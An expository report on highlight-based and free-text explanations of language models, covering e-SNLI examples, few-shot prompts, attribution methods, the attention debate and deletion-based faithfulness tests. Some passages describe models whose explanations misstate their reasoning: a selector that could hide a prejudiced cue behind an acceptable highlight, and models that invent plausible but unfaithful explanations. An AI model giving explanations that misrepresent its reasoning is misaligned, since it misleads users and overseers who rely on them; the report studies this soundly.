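# Extraction-based and free-form explanations of language models, and their use in few-shot prompting

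## What the two kinds of explanation are

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. It can label a film review as positive or answer a question about a document, but the answer alone does not show what led to it. Researchers therefore attach two main kinds of explanation to answers. Extraction-based explanations, also called "highlights" or "extractive rationales", are words, phrases or sentences from the input, marked as the basis for the answer. Free-form explanations, also called "free-text rationales" or "natural language explanations", give reasons in ordinary sentences, which may use words and facts that do not appear in the input. The word "rationale" alone can mean either kind.

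Hartmann and Sonntag (2022), in *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations*, define the two kinds of explanation formally. If the input is a sequence of words $x = (x_1, \dots, x_L)$, a highlight is a sequence of scores $a = (a_1, \dots, a_L)$, where $a_i$ is the importance of $x_i$. The scores are often just 1 for marked words and 0 for unmarked ones. A free-form explanation is a new sequence of words $e = (e_1, \dots, e_M)$ of any length. A 20-word input has $2^{20}$ possible 0/1 highlights, about a million, and each selects words from the input, while the number of possible free-form explanations is unlimited.

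### One pair of sentences, explained both ways

The e-SNLI dataset (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) contains both kinds of explanation. It builds on the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, which has about 570,000 pairs of sentences, each with a premise and a hypothesis. The task is to label each pair as entailment if the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradiction if the premise rules it out, and neutral if neither holds.

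In one pair, the premise describes a toddler followed by a woman in a wheelchair, and the hypothesis calls the woman his grandmother. The label is neutral. The highlight is the word "grandmother", and the written explanation is that the woman may not be his grandmother.

Camburu and colleagues' method of collecting the data shaped both kinds of explanation. Crowdworkers saw each pair already labeled. They first marked the words they considered essential to the label, then wrote a sentence using at least half of them. The sentence also had to include some unmarked words, because the researchers wanted it to state the link between the key words. For neutral pairs, annotators could mark words only in the hypothesis. They could mark "grandmother" but not "woman" in the premise, although the explanation depends on the difference between the two. The researchers graded a random sample of 1,000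 written explanations by hand and estimated the error rate at just under 10% overall and nearly 20% for entailment pairs.

The highlight on "grandmother" shows only which word the label depends on. It doesn't show whether the word contradicts the premise, follows from it, or goes beyond it. If the premise had described the woman as a teenager, the label would have been contradiction, and the same highlight would still have been suitable. The highlight also leaves out the everyday knowledge needed to choose the label, which is that a woman near a toddler can be a nurse or a neighbor. The free-form sentence states how the word relates to the premise and hints at this knowledge.

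Annotators can highlight the same words for different reasons. *LITEX* (2025) studies why annotators who agree on a label still explain it differently. In one of its e-SNLI examples, two annotators both marked "sweatshirt" and "tank top", but one wrote that people do not usually wear the two together, and the other that nobody wears a tank top in Alaska. A trained annotator also sorted the explanations of 1,002 e-SNLI pairs into eight types of reasoning for the study, and 61% of the pairs had explanations of more than one type for the same label. The most common type relied on social norms or typical causes and effects that the text did not mention.

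Highlights work better when the label depends on words that visibly contradict each other. In an e-SNLI pair shown by Hartmann and Sonntag, the premise has a blond child, the hypothesis gives the child brown hair, and the label is contradiction. With "blond" and "brown" highlighted, few readers need a written explanation. The grandmother pair is close to the worst case, because a neutral label depends on something the premise leaves out, which can't be highlighted. In *Teach Me to Explain*, a review of 65 datasets of explanations, Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) conclude that highlighting cannot justify neutral e-SNLI pairs. They make the same point about a dataset of online comments labeled for personal attacks, where a comment counts as harmless because it contains no insult, so there is nothing to highlight.

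Readers can also disagree about what a highlight is for. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) distinguishes between reading a highlight as a summary, from which someone could still work out an answer, and reading it as evidence for a decision already made, possibly based on the whole text. The highlight looks the same in both cases. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a user study on fake reviews, one participant asked for a short note beside the highlights explaining their relevance, which is in effect a free-form explanation.

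A free-form explanation can include made-up facts, which a highlight can't do even when it marks the wrong words. Yu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation-Aware Soft Ensemble Empowers Large Language Model In-Context Learning*, had a language model write several explanations per question and then weighted its answers by them. In the premise of one of their e-SNLI examples, a man works on a computer while two people talk. In the hypothesis, the two chat while "the IT guy" removes a virus. The correct label is neutral, but one of the nine generated explanations was "The man on the computer is the IT guy", followed by the answer entailment. Nothing in the premise supports that explanation.

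People also write bad explanations. Wiegreffe and Marasović report that in one version of CoS-E, a commonsense question dataset, the explanation "rivers flow trough valleys" is given for 529 different questions, probably by a single annotator.

A reader also can't reliably recover one kind of explanation from the other. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) reports a separate dataset for the same task, in which annotators' sentences mentioned on average 57% of the words they had highlighted. Annotators often highlighted a whole clause but discussed only a few of its words.

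### Explanations inside a few-shot prompt

The human-written explanations in such datasets have a second use, as part of the text that people feed to a model. In few-shot prompting, the user places a few solved examples in the prompt and ends with an unsolved one. The model continues the pattern. Its weights, the numbers fixed during training, stay as they were, and researchers call what the model picks up from the examples in-context learning. Here is a prompt with two solved examples, abridged from e-SNLI, and the grandmother pair left open:

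```
Label each pair entailment, neutral or contradiction.

Premise: A man leans over a pickup truck.
Hypothesis: The man is touching the truck.
Answer: entailment

Premise: An adult holds a stick.
Hypothesis: The adult is empty-handed.
Answer: contradiction

Premise: A woman in a wheelchair follows a toddler.
Hypothesis: The toddler is near his grandmother.
Answer:
```

The most likely continuation is one of the three labels. The same prompt with free-form explanations has one more line per solved example:

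```
Label each pair entailment, neutral or contradiction,
and explain the label.

Premise: A man leans over a pickup truck.
Hypothesis: The man is touching the truck.
Answer: entailment
Explanation: Leaning over a truck means touching it.

Premise: An adult holds a stick.
Hypothesis: The adult is empty-handed.
Answer: contradiction
Explanation: Someone with a stick in hand is not empty-handed.

Premise: A woman in a wheelchair follows a toddler.
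Hypothesis: The toddler is near his grandmother.
Answer:
```

Now the model tends to write a label and then its own explanation. For an extraction-based version, the user would replace each explanation with a list of words from the pair, such as "leans over, touching". The explanation line can also come before the answer line, so that the model writes its reasons first and they can influence the label. The best-known format of this kind is chain of thought, in which the model reasons step by step before answering.

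Real prompts vary a lot in length and in how carefully they are written. Yu and colleagues allowed up to 48 solved examples. The e-SNLI prompt in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) puts explanations after the labels, as above, and some contain very little detail. The explanation for one entailment example is only "a guy is someone".

This report follows Yu and colleagues in dividing explanations of language models into extraction-based and free-form. They also said that both kinds can improve few-shot learning, but the methods they described, which put explanations before or after the answer, all use free-form written sentences, as do their own experiments. Whether marked words help in a prompt has to be tested separately.

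### Faithfulness and plausibility

People wrote the e-SNLI explanations to justify a label, with no model involved. An explanation meant to account for a model's answer can be judged separately on faithfulness and plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what led the model to its answer. Plausibility is how convincing people find it, regardless of what the model did. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) adds utility, which is whether the explanation helps someone reach a goal, such as deciding when to rely on the model.

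An explanation can be faithful and still seem absurd to readers. Camburu and colleagues describe an earlier finding about a classifier that sorted documents into two topics, Christianity and atheism, with 94% accuracy. It separated them by words in the message headers, such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". Highlighting "Posting" would accurately explain what that classifier did, but no reader would accept the word as a reason to think a document is about atheism.

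The reverse case can occur with a classifier that receives only the hypothesis, without the premise. Such a classifier can correctly label 67% of the test pairs in the Stanford corpus because the people who wrote the hypotheses had writing habits that correlate with the labels. For example, "friends" and "old" appear very often in neutral hypotheses. If this classifier labels the grandmother pair neutral, somebody could attach the explanation that the woman in the wheelchair may not be the boy's grandmother. That explanation correctly justifies the label and is entirely plausible, but it is certainly unfaithful because the classifier had no access to the text about the woman in the wheelchair.

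Camburu and colleagues tested whether such habits could also produce good explanations. They trained a network to write explanations from the hypothesis alone and checked its output on the first 100 test items. About 7 explanations were correct, while a network of the same design trained to give labels got 66 right. They took this as evidence that explanations are much harder to produce from superficial cues than labels are. This is somewhat reassuring for that type of network, but the result does not extend to a model that reads both sentences and writes fluently. Such a model could choose the label from a telltale word and still write a sensible sentence about the premise.

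Wiegreffe and Marasović note that researchers usually measure the plausibility of a model's highlight by its overlap with the words people marked, and its faithfulness by how the highlighted words and the remaining words affect the model's prediction. A method that reproduced the human marks perfectly would get a top score for plausibility even if the model had based its prediction on entirely different words.

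### Borderline cases

Wiegreffe and Marasović sorted their 65 datasets into three classes rather than two: highlights, free text, and structured explanations, which are written in natural language but under constraints. They also say that the field had no agreed terminology, and some items don't fit neatly into any scheme.

A sentence copied from the input is an extraction-based explanation, even if it reads like a reason. Several datasets in the review mark whole sentences as explanations, including FEVER, where the task is to check a claim against text, and one marks a paragraph. The e-SNLI explanations also reuse words from the input, but they are free-form because the annotator adds other words to connect them.

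Most structured explanations are free-form, because they consist of newly written text. In WorldTree, a set of school science questions, an explanation is a chain of about six written facts linked by the words they share. Another project required annotators to use phrases from both the question and the passage and limited them to a small set of connecting expressions. Hartmann and Sonntag describe semi-structured explanations as natural-language text combined with an explicit indication of which parts of the input it applies to. Such an explanation contains one of each kind, and the two parts can be judged separately. One dataset that the review lists as structured, however, consists of groups of highlighted words, so it is extraction-based by the definition used here.

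Sun covers a more elaborate type of highlight that marks pairs of spans. A fact-checking example links "the most populous county in the USA" in one part of the input to "Los Angeles County" in another. For the toddler and the woman, a pair would link "woman" to "grandmother", repairing the omission that annotators had to make under the e-SNLI form. The reader would still have to work out whether the two spans matched, conflicted or left the question open. Sun also treats chain of thought as a separate form because researchers introduced it mainly to improve performance, though by its wording alone it is free-form.

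Explanations that turn highlights into sentences are the hardest to classify. Sun presents two such systems. G-TEx encodes a model's highlights as a graph and fine-tunes the model to write explanations guided by the graph. CLUE uses pairs of spans to steer a model, without further training, toward explaining which agreements and conflicts in the evidence make it uncertain. Both systems produce free-form text, which can contain invented claims, and Sun tests the faithfulness of the finished sentences separately.

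Highlighting may also help less than hoped. *LITEX* had three models pick out key words in e-SNLI pairs and write explanations based on them, then scored how similar in meaning these were to human explanations, from 0 to 1. Highlighting made no real difference for GPT-4o (0.554 with it, 0.556 without). DeepSeek-v3's score rose slightly, from 0.428 to 0.464, and Llama-3.3-70B's fell from 0.466 to 0.367. Telling the models what types of reasoning people use brought all three closer to the human explanations. This fits the sweatshirt and tank top example, where the annotators marked the same words and differed only in the reason they gave.

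## How extraction-based explanations are produced and tested

Researchers get highlights from a model in three main ways. They can score each word of the input after the model has answered, build the model so that only a few selected words reach the part that answers, or ask the model which words mattered. In each case, a reader can't tell from the highlighted words alone how well they reflect what the model did. Checking this takes a separate test, usually deleting those words and running the model again.

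### Scoring words after the answer

Feature attribution methods give each part of the input a score for its influence on the output. Let $f(x)$ be the probability that the model assigns to its own answer on the input $x$. When a language model labels a text, this is the probability of the label as the next word. Inside the model, each word is a list of numbers, the vector $x_i$. The gradient method scores a word by how strongly $f$ reacts to tiny changes in that vector:

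$$s_i = \left\lVert \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i} \right\rVert$$

This score is never negative, so it doesn't show whether a word counts for the answer or against it. Gradient × input keeps the sign by multiplying the gradient by the vector itself:

$$s_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Occlusion doesn't use gradients. It removes the word, runs the model again and records how far the probability falls:

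$$s_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$$

The gradient methods need access to the model's weights, but they score every word in a single backward pass. Occlusion works on any model that outputs probabilities, but it needs one extra run per word.

All three methods can miss a word when another word would have the same effect. Suppose a comment contains two insults, and a classifier gives the label "attack" a probability of 0.9 if the text contains either insult or both, and 0.1 if it contains neither. Deleting one insult changes nothing, so occlusion gives each a score of 0. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, avoids this by using a formula from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. It adds the words in every possible order and averages the change in probability that each word makes. Whichever insult is added first raises the probability by 0.8, and the second doesn't change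 it. Each insult comes first in half the orders, so each gets a score of 0.4. Even a short text has too many subsets of words to test, so in practice SHAP estimates the averages from a sample.

LIME repeatedly deletes a random set of words from the input and records the model's output each time. It then fits a simple model to the results, typically one that adds up a weight for each word present, and uses the weights as scores. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, so its scores don't depend on the model's behavior at a single point.

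No method is best on every task. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models*, compared six methods on four classification tasks. LIME did better than a gradient-weighted form of attention on reading comprehension but worse on sentences from film reviews. They therefore chose a method for each text, picking the one whose highlight changed the output most when masked. This improved the results on deletion tests, which is not very surprising because those tests measure nearly the same quantity.

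Turning scores into a highlight takes one more step. Suppose a model labels "The plot drags but the acting is superb" as positive, with these made-up scores:

| The | plot | drags | but | the | acting | is | superb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.04 | −0.20 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.55 |

A top-$k$ cut keeps the $k$ highest-scoring words. With $k = 3$, it marks "superb", "acting" and "but". A contiguous cut keeps the run of $k$ neighboring words with the highest total score, in this case "acting is superb". This is easier to read, but it includes "is", which hardly mattered. The word "drags" had the second-largest effect, but neither cut marks it because it counts against the answer.

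Researchers often set $k$, the number of words to highlight, to the average length of human highlights in the dataset, or to 20% of the text when the dataset has none. The length of a highlight is therefore usually a convention and is weak evidence of how many words the model used. A method called MExGen adapts methods such as LIME and SHAP to models that generate longer text, and scores spans of the input. Another, AMPLIFY, puts top-scoring words into few-shot prompts.

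### The dispute over attention weights

Attention weights once seemed to provide a score for each word without extra computation. An attention layer computes a weighted average of the vectors for the words, with weights that are positive and add up to 1. Researchers often displayed the weights as a heat map over the text and took the darkest words as the reasons for the output.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this practice on recurrent networks, a common design for text before transformers. They first compared attention weights with gradient scores using Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 when two orderings match and around 0 when they are unrelated. The average was only 0.37 on IMDB film reviews and about 0.1 on newsgroup posts. With a simpler network that handled each word on its own, the average rose to about 0.65 on both datasets. The recurrent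 network probably scored lower because, like a transformer, it mixes information between words before it applies attention. A high weight on one position is then not necessarily a high weight on the word there.

Jain and Wallace also searched for different weights that would leave the output unchanged, and very often found them. In one scathing review, the original weights emphasized "waste", and the model's output was 0.01 on a scale where 1 means positive. The output stayed at 0.01 when they moved the weight to other words, mostly "was". They concluded that a heat map of the original weights would mislead people, since "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible for the output.

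Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlations but not their argument from altered weights. Jain and Wallace had set the altered weights separately for each text, whereas in a working model a trained component computes the weights, and nobody had shown that a network could learn to produce the altered ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a highlight can be one valid explanation without being the only one. They found that on some datasets the attention layer hardly affected performance. On news topics, fixing all the weights at the same value lowered F1 (a score that combines precision and recall) only from 0.964 to 0.960, so altering the weights there could show very little.

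They then trained whole networks to match the original predictions while making the attention weights as different as possible from the original ones. To compare the two sets of weights, they used each to guide a simple classifier that processes every word in isolation. On IMDB, the classifier scored 0.905 with the original weights and 0.700 with the altered ones. For detecting diabetes from hospital notes, the scores were 0.753 and 0.503, though a similar task about anemia showed no difference. The higher scores on IMDB and diabetes show that the original weights contained usable information about which words matter.

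That is a fairly weak defense of heat maps, because attention weights can carry some information and still be a worse guide than other scores. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why anyone who wants faithful scores for input words would prefer attention to methods designed to produce them. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) called the debate "unlikely to be resolved soon". For the narrower task of choosing highlights, though, deletion tests mostly favor gradients and LIME over attention.

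### Models that select words before they answer

Attribution scores estimate which input words influenced a trained model's prediction. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) avoids the need for an estimate by making word selection part of the model. A selector picks words from the text, and a predictor receives only those words.

For each word, the selector outputs a probability of keeping it. A random draw from these probabilities gives a mask $z$, with $z_t = 1$ for kept words and $z_t = 0$ for the rest. The predictor, $\mathrm{enc}$, maps the kept words to an answer, and $y$ is the correct answer. Training adjusts both parts to minimize the expected value of this cost:

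$$\lVert \mathrm{enc}(z,x)-y\rVert^2+\lambda_1\sum_t z_t+\lambda_2\sum_t|z_t-z_{t-1}|$$

The first term is the prediction error. The second counts the kept words, and without it the selector could keep the whole text. The third counts the switches between kept and dropped words, which discourages gaps. For example, the masks 01110 and 10101 both keep three words, but the first has two switches and the second has four. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of the two penalties. Training can't try every mask, because the number of masks doubles with each extra word, so it samples a few and makes the selector more likely to choose those with a low total loss.

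This training doesn't require people to mark any words. Lei and colleagues used about 1.5 million beer reviews, each with star ratings for aspects such as appearance and smell. For a review that gave five stars for appearance, the selector kept "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". On nearly 1,000 reviews in which people had labeled each sentence by aspect, 96% of the words selected for appearance came from sentences labeled as being about appearance, compared with 81% for a model that used attention weights. This test measures plausibility. Lei and colleagues rely on the design for faithfulness, because the predictor receives only the selected words.

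The sampling makes training unstable. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020), written together by the four researchers from the attention dispute, introduced a simpler method called FRESH. FRESH first trains an ordinary classifier on full texts and uses it only to score words, by attention or gradients. It uses the scores to select a short highlight from each text, then trains a second classifier from scratch on the highlights alone. The scores don't have to be faithful to the first classifier, because the second one makes the predictions and receives only the highlighted words. Even someone who agrees with Jain and Wallace can therefore accept the use of attention weights here.

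The table gives the F1 score of the best version of each method on five tasks. Jain and colleagues used BERT, a transformer from 2018, for both methods.

| Task | Text kept | Full text | FRESH | Lei and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences (SST) | 20% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| News topics | 20% | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Medical trial abstracts | 10% | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
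| Full film reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Reading comprehension (MultiRC) | 20% | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.64 |

FRESH's scores also varied less across random seeds. On SST, the older method scored between 0.49 and 0.83 over five seeds when it had to keep an unbroken span, while FRESH, using attention scores, stayed between 0.80 and 0.82.

Jain and colleagues also asked people to do the classifier's task from the highlights. People labeled 92% of film reviews correctly from unbroken FRESH highlights and 84% from a random stretch of the same length, so most of any long review reveals its verdict. On reading comprehension, they scored 69% with FRESH highlights, 65% with random ones and 87% with highlights made by people. This suggests that a highlight that is enough for a classifier may be of little use to a reader.

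Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't explain why the extractor chose particular words or how the classifier used them. It also explains only the newly trained classifier, so a select-then-predict model can't explain why an existing chatbot gave an answer.

### When the selection gives away the answer

The guarantee has a further weakness: the predictor uses only the selected words, but the selection can contain the answer. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* describes a selector that marks words near the start of a text for one label and near the end for another. The predictor could then infer the label from the position of the marks and ignore what the words mean. The highlight would still list exactly what the predictor received, but a reader would learn nothing from it.

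To test whether real selections carry such signals, that paper trained another network to guess a model's answer from the pattern of marks, without the words. On a news dataset with four topics, where chance is 25%, the network correctly guessed 41% of the answers from Lei and colleagues' method and 35% of those from FRESH. A second network used counts of punctuation marks, capital letters and words in the highlighted text. It reached 47% and 43% respectively, compared with 41% from the same counts on full texts. The effects for FRESH are small. These results show that the signals were available to the predictor, and nothing in the models' training prevents it from using them, but they don't prove that it did.

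A selector can also determine the answer from one part of the text and highlight another part that looks like a more acceptable reason. In an example from the same paper, a reviewer likes a film about the history of Iran but is disappointed that it is so short. Suppose "Iran" predicts negative reviews in the training data even more reliably than "disappointed" does. A selector trained to imitate human highlights could classify the review as negative because of "Iran", then pass only "disappointed" to the predictor. The predictor would answer "negative", and the highlight would hide the prejudice behind the answer.

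The proposed remedy reverses the order, so that the predictor first answers from the full text. The selector then looks for words from which the same predictor gives the same answer, and the system checks that it does. This also avoids the loss of performance in the table above, where the score on SST falls from 0.90 to 0.81. However, the highlight is only evidence that supports the answer, and other words may have mattered just as much. Many highlights can pass the check, including trivial ones such as the single word "nice" in a long product review.

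### Asking the model which words mattered

Instead of using these methods, a chatbot's user can ask the model to list the words that mattered most to its answer. Such a list is a self-explanation, an explanation a model gives of its own answer when asked. This works even with closed models such as GPT-4, whose weights outsiders can't inspect. But nothing in the procedure ensures that the list reflects the computation that produced the answer. The model generates the list like any other text, and may simply name the words a person would be likely to name.

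Two studies compare the words that models list as explanations with attribution scores. In *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in text classification*, Brandl and Eberle (2024, revised 2026) asked models for a label and then, in a second prompt, for individual words from the text that supported it. Without a limit, models listed about 80% of the words in short film-review sentences, where people had marked about 30%. Brandl and Eberle therefore capped the number of words for each sentence at the human count, although the models did not always stay within it. Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024) set a similar limit in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, and note that models can return the wrong number of words or words that are not in the text.

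### Testing a highlight by deleting words

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, collected seven datasets with human highlights and proposed two measures of faithfulness that later studies widely adopted. Both start from $p(y|x)$, the probability that the model gives to its answer $y$ on the full text $x$. Comprehensiveness is the drop in this probability after someone deletes the highlight $r$:

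$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(y|x) - p(y|x \setminus r)$$

Sufficiency is the drop when the model receives only the highlight:

$$\text{sufficiency} = p(y|x) - p(y|r)$$

Suppose a model gives its answer a probability of 0.90 on the full text, 0.35 without the highlight and 0.85 on the highlight alone. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55, and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. A good highlight has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. If the model still gave 0.88 without the highlight, comprehensiveness would be only 0.02, because the rest of the text, like the highlight, would be enough for the answer.

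For methods that score every word, DeYoung and colleagues calculate each measure using several shares of the top-scoring words, from 1% to 50%, and average the results. They also test random scores for comparison. The table shows results for e-SNLI and full film reviews, and the last column shows agreement with human highlights.

| Scores from | Compreh., e-SNLI | Suffic., e-SNLI | Compreh., films | Suffic., films | Agreement, films |
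|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.105 | 0.583 | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.417 |
| Gradient | 0.180 | 0.472 | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.385 |
| LIME | 0.437 | 0.389 | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.280 |
| Random | 0.081 | 0.487 | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.259 |

On film reviews, attention matched human judgments most closely, but LIME did best on both deletion measures, so the most plausible method was not the most faithful. On e-SNLI, attention did worse than random scores on sufficiency. The deletion measures favor LIME because it also derives its scores from deleting words.

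Both numbers depend partly on the model. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, point out that many models favor one label even when the input is empty. If the model in the example gave its answer a probability of 0.85 on an empty input, the sufficiency of 0.05 would not be evidence for the highlight, since an empty highlight would score the same. They rescale both measures by the gap between the model's probabilities on the full text and on the empty input. If the empty input gave 0.30, the gap would be 0.60, and the rescaled comprehensiveness would be 0.55 / 0.60, or about 0.92.

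Deletion also creates unnatural inputs. A model trained on complete sentences may never have processed a text like "five ten" or a review with its adjectives cut out, and networks can behave unpredictably on unfamiliar input. When the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.35, some of the drop may come from the strangeness of the remaining text rather than the loss of evidence, and the test can't separate the two effects. Comparing the result with those of random deletions of the same length helps, because random deletions also leave strange text, though perhaps not equally strange.

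Carton and colleagues retrained the model on highlights alone, so that short fragments became normal input. This raised accuracy on fragments in four of six datasets, with a large gain on e-SNLI, which suggests that unfamiliar input had been part of the problem. The retrained model's results show how well the highlights can support a prediction, but not what the original model relied on. The e-SNLI highlights may also leak the label, as in select-then-predict models. They covered nearly 40% of the words in entailment pairs and 16% in neutral pairs, where annotators could mark only the hypothesis. A model trained on those highlights could learn to predict the label from the amount and position of the marked text.

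Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, blend each unwanted word with a padding symbol, a filler that carried no information during the model's training, instead of deleting the word outright. Their method adjusts the blend step by step so that the kept text strongly indicates the label, the rest doesn't, and the kept words form compact stretches. Because the method directly optimizes versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness, a good score on those measures is weak evidence that the highlight is faithful.

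### Human highlights as a standard

Researchers often judge a highlight by comparing it with what people marked. Carton and colleagues instead ran the deletion tests on the human highlights themselves, across six datasets. The highlights often scored poorly. With RoBERTa, the most accurate model they tried, average comprehensiveness was only between 0.3 and 0.5. In five of the six datasets, RoBERTa also kept less of its confidence when given only the highlighted words than at least one of the older, less accurate models did.

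Human highlights can score low for several reasons. For a claim about the release year of the album *No Way Out*, the highlight left out the album's title, and the model's probability fell sharply when it received only the highlight. In an abusive comment, the annotator marked one insult but missed another, so deleting the marked one changed the probability by only 0.001. Both highlights were faulty because they were incomplete. In an e-SNLI pair, a man sits on a couch in the premise and lies on it in the hypothesis. The annotator reasonably marked the two verbs, but the model couldn't reach its answer from them alone. Here the low score reflects how the model worked, and a person would still find the highlight a good reason for the label.

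People don't fully agree on what to highlight. DeYoung and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 0.74 for e-SNLI and 0.62 for yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Matching human highlights is still a reasonable goal for plausibility, but it doesn't test faithfulness.

### Asked-for highlights compared with attributions

Brandl and Eberle tested four open models from 2023 and 2024, Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Mixtral. The models labeled film-review sentences as positive or negative, in English, Danish and Italian, and detected signs of forced labor in news articles. They asked a model for highlights only when it had answered correctly. For comparison, they used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an attribution method that passes the output score backward through the network and divides it among the inputs at each layer.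 From the LRP results, they kept as many top-scoring words as people had marked.

On the English sentences, the models' own lists agreed moderately with human highlights, with a kappa of 0.53 to 0.60 for three models and 0.32 to 0.35 for Mixtral. Agreement between LRP and people was mostly close to zero. On the news articles, kappa depended on the type of evidence. It was 0.24 to 0.44 for physical and sexual violence, which has obvious keywords, but only 0.06 to 0.16 for abuse of vulnerability.

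To measure faithfulness, Brandl and Eberle masked the words each explanation had marked and recorded the change in the probability of the answer. Human highlights, the models' lists and LRP scored about the same, and their order varied by task and model. Brandl and Eberle take this as support for simply asking the model, since the lists look better to people and seem no less faithful. However, the similar scores may reflect the test more than the explanations. The words with the highest LRP scores were typically in the instructions, such as the question or the definition of a label, but the researchers masked words only in the text. The comparison therefore left out much of what LRP had identified as important.

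Fayyaz and colleagues reached a different conclusion in 2024. They used e-SNLI, the fact-checking dataset FEVER and short biographies of medical professionals, and included cases that the models got wrong. They measured the flip rate, the share of answers that change after masking. Before fine-tuning, this measure was almost useless on e-SNLI and FEVER because the models gave most inputs the same label. For Mistral and Llama 2, masking the entire text changed fewer than 2% of the answers. So they fine-tuned the three open models on each task and tested again. The table gives the flip rates on e-SNLI after fine-tuning, in percent.

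| Words masked | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed by the model | 16.3 | 33.0 | 22.3 |
| Highest attention | 43.7 | 31.3 | 29.7 |
| Highest gradient | 50.0 | 46.7 | 45.0 |
| Highest gradient × input | 41.3 | 46.0 | 46.0 |
| Random | 27.0 | 26.7 | 28.3 |
| Marked by people | 50.0 | 50.0 | 51.0 |

For two of the three models, the words that the model listed mattered less than random ones. This may be partly because the models sometimes listed too few words, or words that were not in the text, which left less to mask. In all nine comparisons across the three datasets, the best attribution method beat the model's own list, and plain gradients beat attention. Some margins were tiny. For Llama 3 on the medical biographies, the best attribution method beat the model's list by about three biographies.

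The two studies' plausibility results also differ. After Fayyaz and colleagues fine-tuned their models, gradient scores matched human highlights on e-SNLI and FEVER better than the models' lists did. In the other study, the lists matched human highlights on the biographies clearly better than LRP did for two of the three models. These results don't directly contradict each other, because LRP and gradients are different methods and only Fayyaz and colleagues fine-tuned their models. Both studies also used old models. GPT-4 Turbo, the strongest model that Fayyaz and colleagues asked for lists, already matched human highlights better than the smaller models did, but the researchers couldn't compute gradients for it or measure its flip rate.

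For an open model that has learned its task, the evidence suggests that gradient scores are a better guide to which words affected the answer than a list of words the model itself provides. But gradient scores may miss some of those words. On e-SNLI, masking words marked by people who had never seen the model changed at least as many answers as masking words chosen by any of the attribution methods tested.

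## How free-form explanations are produced

Language models usually write free-form explanations. Researchers first trained models on large collections of human-written explanations, then tried using only a few dozen, and chatbots now write explanations on request. All these models learn from text in which people justify answers. A method from 2026 instead trains a model to turn the numbers inside another model into sentences.

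### Pipelines and joint models

In 2018, Camburu and colleagues trained networks to write explanations like those in e-SNLI. A year later, Rajani and colleagues did the same with CoS-E, a set of explanations they had collected for the multiple-choice questions in CommonsenseQA. They trained two separate models, one to write an explanation and another to answer the question with its help.

Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, compared two designs for such systems. In a pipeline, one model reads the input $x$ and writes an explanation $e$. A second model then predicts the answer $y$ from the explanation alone, or from the explanation and the list of possible answers:

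$$e \sim p_1(e \mid x), \qquad y \sim p_2(y \mid e)$$

A joint model writes the answer and the explanation as one piece of text. In the version that Wiegreffe and colleagues tested, the answer comes first:

$$p(y, e \mid x) = p(y \mid x)\; p(e \mid x, y)$$

The pipeline is the free-form counterpart of the models that select words before they answer. Its second model never receives the input, so whatever it uses must be in the explanation. In the joint model, by contrast, the term $p(y \mid x)$ doesn't contain $e$, so the explanation can't influence the answer and need not describe how the model reached it. Narang and colleagues, who developed this joint model in 2020, warned that it might "just make up a reasonable-sounding explanation".

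### Why pipelines do worse on reasoning tasks

Wiegreffe and colleagues built both designs from T5-Base, a transformer with 220 million parameters, so the pipeline had twice as many parameters as the joint model. They used e-SNLI and two versions of CoS-E, one with three possible answers per question and one with five. To compare the explanations, they trained a model to predict the answer from human-written explanations alone, then gave it explanations from each source. The table shows the percentage of answers it predicted correctly.

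| Dataset | Human explanations | Pipeline's explanations | Joint model's explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 97.7 | 89.1 | 90.5 |
| CoS-E, three options | 84.8 | 53.5 | 62.0 |
| CoS-E, five options | 68.6 | 45.5 | 53.2 |

The pipeline column also gives the accuracy of the whole pipeline. Other figures in the paper imply that T5 scored about 91%, 69% and 62% on the three datasets when it read only the input and wrote no explanation. The pipeline's accuracy was therefore about 2 points lower on e-SNLI and 16 points lower on each version of CoS-E.

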